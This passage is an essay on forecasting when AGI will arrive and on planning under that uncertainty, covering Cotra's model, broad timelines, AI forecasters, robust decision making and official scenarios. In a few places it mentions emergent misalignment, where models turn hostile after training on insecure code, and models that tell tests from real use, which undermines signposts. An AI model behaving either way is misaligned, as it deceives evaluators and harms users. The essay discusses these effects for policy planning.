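The limit holds only if brute force would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style network would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, even if it were as large as a brain. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that something fairly close to that design would be a strong contender, especially if there were decades for further inventions.

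Yudkowsky had noticed a tension in his own position. The model gives an upper limit if the brute-force method could work, but if it could not, there is less reason to call the model's dates too late. He ended up arguing that the model provides little information about dates, and that he expected AGI sooner for other reasons.

### The parameter that failed

Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten uses a report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs to Cotra's model with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, as had Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. By the formula above, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate.

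The forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. The main error was in algorithmic efficiency, which roughly tripled each year, whereas Cotra had assumed it would improve by about 30% a year. This error accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a log scale. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

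Cotra had relied on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Alexander thinks the study misled her because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find. The study implied gains of only about 70% a year, so using its rate unadjusted would have removed less than a third of her error about algorithmic progress.

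The rate of algorithmic progress was a known unknown. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. But the model treated the rate as a single number, and Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, warned that this made its results too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. A wide distribution for the rate would have corrected much of this, without anyone having to imagine a new invention.

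Alexander reasonably treats the result as encouraging for forecasters, since correcting one or two inputs yields a date that now looks sensible. But that date is also a forecast, and AGI has not arrived to confirm it. Yudkowsky was right that the model's dates were too late. He had said AGI could come sooner if deep learning paid off quickly or if researchers found something better before 2050, and events so far fit the first possibility.

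Nothing has happened to suggest that AI will arrive later than Karnofsky allowed, but his upper limit on the probability has held up less well. He had trouble seeing how anyone could give AI more than a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and the 80,000 Hours figures now add up to about 70%.

### Whether unlisted possibilities mean later or sooner

Some of Cotra's critics concluded that because her model was uncertain, there was no need to worry about AGI arriving soon. Astral Codex Ten calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". AGI could arrive earlier or later than an uncertain model predicts, since inventions the model leaves out would speed up its arrival and obstacles it leaves out would delay it.

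In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) gives an example of the second. He writes that an intelligent observer in the 1960s could have expected a Moon base within years. NASA's share of the federal budget had risen tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. Within another five years it halved, and it never recovered. The growth of spaceflight had depended on this money, which the government cut before the technology reached a physical limit. Yudkowsky's argument that knowledge only accumulates does not apply to budgets, which can fall.

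Depending on the forecast, there may still be reasons to favour one direction. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because developers might have the computing power but lack data, testing or regulatory approval. For distant dates such as 2075, she expected it to understate the chance, because someone would probably have found a different path by then. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who expects AGI in 2027 should worry more about unlisted obstacles than unlisted inventions, and the reverse is true for one who expects it in 2060.

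Without such a reason, a catch-all should widen the distribution on both sides. For example, suppose a forecaster's listed possibilities give a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2040. If the catch-all has a weight of 20%, and the chances under it are 20%, 45% and 70% for the same dates, the combined figures are 12%, 49% and 86%. The median hardly moves, but very early and very late dates both become more likely.

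This widening can look like a delay when the forecast is given in years. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2 to 18 years spans a factor of three on either side of 6 years. Increasing the factor to five gives 1.2 to 30 years. The early end moves by less than a year and the late end by twelve, only because AGI can't arrive in the past.

### The case for broad distributions

Carlini thinks everyone should have wide error bars on the future of language models. In March 2025 he wrote that he would not be surprised if they surpassed experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. He is uncertain partly because he has been wrong before. Until about 2021 he considered language models toys, and he was fairly sure that a system trained to predict text could not write coherently for more than a few paragraphs. Since then he has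 seen models pass one supposed limit after another. He still expects some fundamental obstacle to exponential progress but admits he has no idea what it is.

That is an honest description of an unknown unknown, but nobody can test it, because no result could rule out a limit that hasn't been specified. Carlini asks people who believe in a limit to name in advance something specific that would change their minds if a model did it. The last example he could think of himself was creating new knowledge, which models have arguably done with the mathematical results of 2026.

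Toby Ord, one of the philosophers behind the model-error formula, makes a more numerical case in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He argues that well-informed people disagree so much about AI dates that a narrow forecast requires dismissing many of their views. Individual forecasts are also broader than their headline dates suggest. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks was 2028, but he saw only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

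A policymaker might say that someone with a distribution like Kokotajlo's has no idea when AI will arrive. Ord replies that this understates what the person knows, but is still a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five years.

The objection has some force, because a broad forecast does worse than a narrow one if AGI arrives within the narrow range. Suppose one forecaster spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the next five years and the rest evenly over the following 95. Another spreads 80% evenly over the next 50 years. If AGI arrives in year three, the first forecaster gave that year 16% and the second gave it 1.6%, so the narrow forecast's credibility relative to the broad one rises tenfold. If AGI arrives in year 20, the broad forecast's relative credibility rises about eightfold. Ignoring dates more than 50 years away, and using a standard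 scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability, the narrow forecast scores better on average only if the chance of arrival within five years is above about 47%.

A broad distribution can therefore be the best one available, but it has to change with the evidence or it becomes uninformative. Some of the disagreement Ord relies on comes from surveys done in 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models. He gave about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, several months before METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Someone who started with his distribution and accepted METR's finding should now assign a higher probability to transformative AI in those years.

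### Whether AI forecasters can help

AI systems have become good at forecasting. Most forecasting systems combine a leading language model with software that guides it through lengthy research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), also by Alexander, describes a test question about whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States will halve by 2040. A system from FutureSearch took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. Another from Preseen answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. Their agreement does not show that they are right. In the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions that spring, Preseen's system finished third, behind two people.

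Most tournament questions concern familiar kinds of events, such as elections and wars. The best human and machine forecasters have both been too cautious when forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, shortly before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The model-error formula also requires an estimate of how likely an event is if the main model is wrong. This is a conditional question, and in an earlier test AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

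An AI forecaster is fast enough to answer thousands of short-term questions, so it can build up the long record needed for widening intervals, although a record on elections may not apply to AI research. It can also suggest possibilities that a person has overlooked, but the length of its list does not show how many are still missing.

Researchers could measure how much an AI forecaster's lists leave out by testing a model trained only on text from before 2025. They could ask it to list possible effects of training a language model on insecure code, then check whether general hostility is on the list, how far down it appears, and what probability the model gives it. Repeating this test for many past surprises would give the first real estimate.

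## Planning for several possible courses of AI

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows which forecast is right. Genewein and colleagues note that when growth is exponential, errors in the growth rate compound so quickly that the mean or median prediction may be of little use to decision-makers. For example, if effective compute grows between 5-fold and 20-fold a year, after five years it will have grown between about 3,000-fold and 3.2 million-fold. A plan made for the middle of that range could be useless at either end. Planners can instead look for a policy that works acceptably across many futures.

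### Testing a plan against many futures

Researchers at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision making, which starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle that works roughly as follows:

1. The people involved agree on their goals and list the policies they could adopt and the things they are unsure about.
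2. Analysts run each policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They amend the policy to deal with those conditions, weigh what the change would cost, and test it again.

One example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it drew up a 25-year plan without considering climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 possible futures. It failed in nearly 120 of them, meaning it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The plan tended to fail when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of the rain reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected, all at the same time.

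The agency could cut the failures to about 30 by keeping its early investments, comparing projected supply and demand every five years, and acting if the gap grew too large. It chose a version that also had more recycling and water storage from the start. That version failed in 25 futures. Even customers who doubted climate change came to support the plan, because they did not have to agree on a climate forecast.

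Analysts can also use the method to find an assumption that determines their conclusion. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND tested payments from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses. Lempert and colleagues report that the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any payment above zero.

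AI is harder to plan for, because nobody has a model of AI progress as trustworthy as a model of a water system. The 200 futures also came from varying six quantities in one model, so they did not include futures with other causes. The agency's check every five years partly makes up for this, because it will reveal a gap between supply and demand whatever the cause, including an earthquake or an industry that nobody expected to move in.

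### Three policies and four courses

An invented example shows how the choice might work for AI. A government is considering three policies. It can wait to act until AI causes serious harm. It can prepare by paying for testing, monitoring and emergency plans, without restricting developers. Or it can restrict the computation developers use for training. The scores below represent the overall result of each policy, and higher is better.

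| Policy | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration | Change of method | Sceptic's expected value | Worried official's expected value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 | −20 | −10 | 6.0 | −10.0 | 24 |
| Prepare | 6 | 8 | −8 | −2 | 5.3 | −2.8 | 12 |
| Restrict | 0 | 4 | 4 | −17 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 15 |

Restricting computation works worst if AI development shifts to a new method, because the restriction would not affect a method that needs few chips, like the one Byrnes imagines, and might encourage researchers to look for such a method.

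The expected value of a policy is the sum of its scores under each course, each multiplied by the probability of that course. The sceptic and the worried official could argue about these probabilities for years. The sceptic gives the four courses probabilities of 30%, 55%, 10% and 5%, so waiting has the highest expected value. The official gives them 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%, so restricting does.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 that needs no probabilities. For each course,

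regret = best score of any listed policy − score of the chosen policy

and the planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Under acceleration, for example, the best score is 4, so waiting has a regret of 24. Preparing has the smallest worst regret, 12.

This answer depends on which courses are listed. If nobody had thought of a change of method, the worst regrets would be 24, 12 and 10, and the rule would favour restriction. Both officials give a change of method a probability of 10% or less, but it decides the outcome because the rule counts an unlikely course as much as a likely one. Expected value gives each official the same answer with or without that course, but only because they gave it such a low probability.

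The choice also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a total ban on AI development that scores 8 under acceleration and −20 under steady progress, and never beats the best policy on the other courses. Its worst regret is 30, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best score under acceleration from 4 to 8. This raises the worst regret of preparing to 16, so restriction now has the lowest worst regret, at 15.

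For this reason, regret is more useful for finding a policy's weaknesses than for choosing a policy. Preparing does badly mainly under acceleration. The government could add a rule that it will restrict training if AI research speeds up beyond a set pace. Suppose this rule lowers the policy's score by one point under a plateau and under steady progress, and raises it from −8 to 0 under acceleration. The worst regret then falls to 5. The worried official now slightly prefers the amended policy to restriction (1.7 to 1.5), and the sceptic loses only about 0.8 points by accepting it instead of waiting, so they can agree on a policy despite their different forecasts.

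The compromise assumes that the government would notice the acceleration in time. The worried official should prefer the compromise only if the chance of noticing in time is above about 96%.

### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

Sarma and colleagues also advise governments not to plan around a single date. In their April 2026 review, they call AGI forecasting immature. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential forecasting models, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Weather forecasters learn from thousands of past forecasts, but nobody has ever been able to grade a forecast of AGI's arrival. Some of the measurements also come from interested parties. OpenAI paid to develop the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned of this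 only when OpenAI announced a new model's score.

One review rates growth in computation and investment as highly robust signals of where AI is heading, the continuation of scaling laws as moderately robust, and specific dates as weak. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's first draft, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.

The review recommends using forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. It also recommends matching the timing of each policy to the evidence that bears on it:

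- Security measures should respond to what models can do in tests, before release.
- Support for research and innovation should continue whatever people believe about dates.
- Help for workers can respond to observed job losses, but governments must build the systems for delivering it in advance.

The advice on security is sensible, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. The advice on innovation does not suit every future equally well, because steady public support for AI development could make acceleration more likely, and acceleration may be the most dangerous course. Sarma and colleagues also admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

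### Official scenarios for 2030

Several governments now plan with sets of scenarios. The best known comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four, which Bengio and colleagues adopted in the *International AI Safety Report*:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
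|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks that take people a month, under general direction | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

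Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios and say the evidence is too weak to rule any of them out. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, also without probabilities. They are based on six uncertainties, including how widely people will use AI, how it will affect jobs and whether countries will cooperate. Scenarios with similar technology can therefore have different outcomes. Progress slows in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", for example, but security measures contain most harms in the first, while AI still causes considerable disruption in the second.

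The British team's selection process shows how much a list of scenarios depends on judgment. For its 2023 set, the team began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 team kept the method but had to write new scenarios because AI and geopolitics had changed so much in three years.

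The OECD's scenarios, which use information up to October 2025, may become outdated just as quickly. On 80,000 Hours' faster projection, models would reach month-long tasks in the second half of 2028, about two years earlier than in the OECD's "Progress continues" scenario.

Both sets cover every overall speed of progress, since AI must stall, slow, continue or accelerate, but that makes their other gaps easy to overlook. The OECD scenarios have no separate course for a change of method. Even in the fastest one, most gains come from scaling up existing methods, with help from algorithmic breakthroughs. In the invented example, the course with a change of method determined which policy had the smallest regret. An effect like emergent misalignment could occur in any of the four scenarios, so a policy could pass all four tests without anyone having considered that effect.

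### Signposts and triggers

An adaptive plan names signposts, which are observations that would show one of its assumptions is failing. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for AI. Planners who expect AGI to be far away should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it has largely automated more than half of AI research.

A signpost can go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which the best models were still well below expert level. By September, a model had scored 94%. A signpost based on time horizons would also give no warning of an effect like emergent misalignment. Models that can tell a test from real use could make a signpost unreliable even when it measures the right ability.

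Some planners go further and commit in advance to act when a measured ability crosses a threshold. A company might promise, for example, to strengthen its security if a model can help build a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Many such frameworks include commitments of this kind, which are useful because companies make them before a profitable model is at stake. But a specific commitment has to name the ability it covers, so companies can't make one about an ability nobody has thought of.

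Even a threshold for a foreseen development can be ambiguous when it has to be applied. Anthropic, for example, made conflicting statements about its threshold for faster AI research. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires" partly for this reason. They note that AI has passed professional exams and saturated one hard benchmark after another, but no single result dramatically changed government policy. They prefer to use indicators to guide regular reassessment. This allows for judgment but also for inaction, which the trigger in the invented example was supposed to prevent.

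Of these safeguards, outside access to developers' internal data seems the most likely to reveal an unknown unknown, because the visitors do not have to know in advance what they are looking for. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, contradicted its staff's own expectations. Access would still fail if the developer had not recorded the relevant facts, if it withheld them, or if the surprise came from a small company that nobody was visiting.

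Planners can also use failed forecasts as signposts, much as the water agency used the gap between supply and demand. Suppose a government records 90% intervals for 20 measures of AI, from test scores to reported accidents. If the forecasts are well calibrated and the measures are independent, at least one measure will fall outside its interval 88% of the time, so a single miss is little reason to review the plan. Five or more will fall outside only about 4% of the time, so that many misses would be a good reason to review it, even if nobody could explain them. AI measures tend to move together, so the government would need a threshold higher than five to avoid false alarms. It would also miss any effects that the 20 measures don't capture.

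*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A harm that nobody could reasonably foresee therefore falls outside the definition until it happens. The paper recommends giving policymakers the means to act early, expand their response, and change course as conditions change.

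### Building resilience or gaining time

If planners can't rely on any signpost to reveal a surprise, they can try to limit the damage surprises do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also think estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too poorly founded to guide policy.

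Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning measures taken now to help society cope with unexpected developments. Governments can hire technical experts, require companies to report accidents and protect employees who disclose problems. They can also strengthen defences that work regardless of which AI system an attacker uses. For example, software companies that use AI to find and fix flaws in their own products are safer against both human attackers and models nobody has built yet. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because defenders need it too and partly because a failure at one of a few companies could then affect everyone.

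This argument is strongest for harms that begin small and leave time to recover, such as an attack on a software flaw that the company can then fix. It is weaker if AI research accelerates sharply, because institutions might not adapt quickly enough. It is weaker still for harms that cannot be undone. For example, nobody can take back a model once people around the world have downloaded it.

People who want to slow AI development begin their argument with such cases. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not stop. The argument has since grown stronger as AI research has accelerated. People discover some effects of a model only after studying it for a while, so the faster new models arrive, the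 more of them developers will have built before anyone knows about a problem.

Betley's team published its result on emergent misalignment about nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model the team used. If each new generation of models took six weeks to train, developers would train six more during a delay of that length. If they also waited 90 days between generations, as Amodei has discussed, they would train two.

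Slowing AI development helps only if people use the extra time to study the models, and only if most leading developers slow down. A pause would let chips accumulate, so progress could be faster than usual afterward. Slowing down also has unforeseeable effects, such as who gains influence while others wait.

The two approaches overlap more than their supporters usually suggest. Reporting accidents and training government experts would help in either case, and a slower pace would give institutions more time to become resilient. The approaches conflict mainly over measures such as restricting access to powerful models, which would allow more time for observation but leave many defenders without the best tools. The case for resilience relies on slow change, so METR's finding at Anthropic weakens it somewhat. The finding does not refute the case, because faster research inside one company need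 not mean that the rest of the economy changes faster.

### Whether such plans commit to anything

A plan can prepare for several futures and still be specific. The water agency immediately spent money on recycling, and set a date for its next review and a limit on the gap it would tolerate. An AI plan of the same kind would state who measures what, which result requires action, who must act and how soon. Without such details, advice to be flexible and robust can be empty, and one complaint about planning for many futures is that it avoids hard choices. Much of the official advice on AI lists only things that few people would oppose, such as more expertise and better monitoring.

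Some choices also cannot be hedged. For example, a government can't both allow and forbid the same training run. Testing the choice against many possible futures only shows which bad outcomes the government would be accepting.

People also cite uncertainty about AI as a reason either to hold off regulating it or to halt its development. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. Whether a measure is justified depends on its cost and the loss it would prevent, as well as on how likely it is to be needed. If it costs c and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the chance of needing it is above c/L. For example, a $1 billion testing programme that would prevent a $100 billion loss is worthwhile if that chance is above 1%, while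 a $50 billion halt to training that would prevent the same loss requires a chance above 50%.

This reasoning fails when L has no limit. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a remote catastrophe. An opponent can just as easily claim that the precaution would cause some unspecified catastrophe. Neither argument is a reason to prefer one policy to another unless somebody can say why unforeseen harms are more likely under one of them.

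How long a measure takes to prepare and how easily a government can reverse it are often better guides. A government could pass a law now that lets it halt a dangerous training run, then decide whether to use that power once it has more evidence. If it waits for the evidence before drafting the law, and AI research is accelerating, the training run may be over before the law takes effect.
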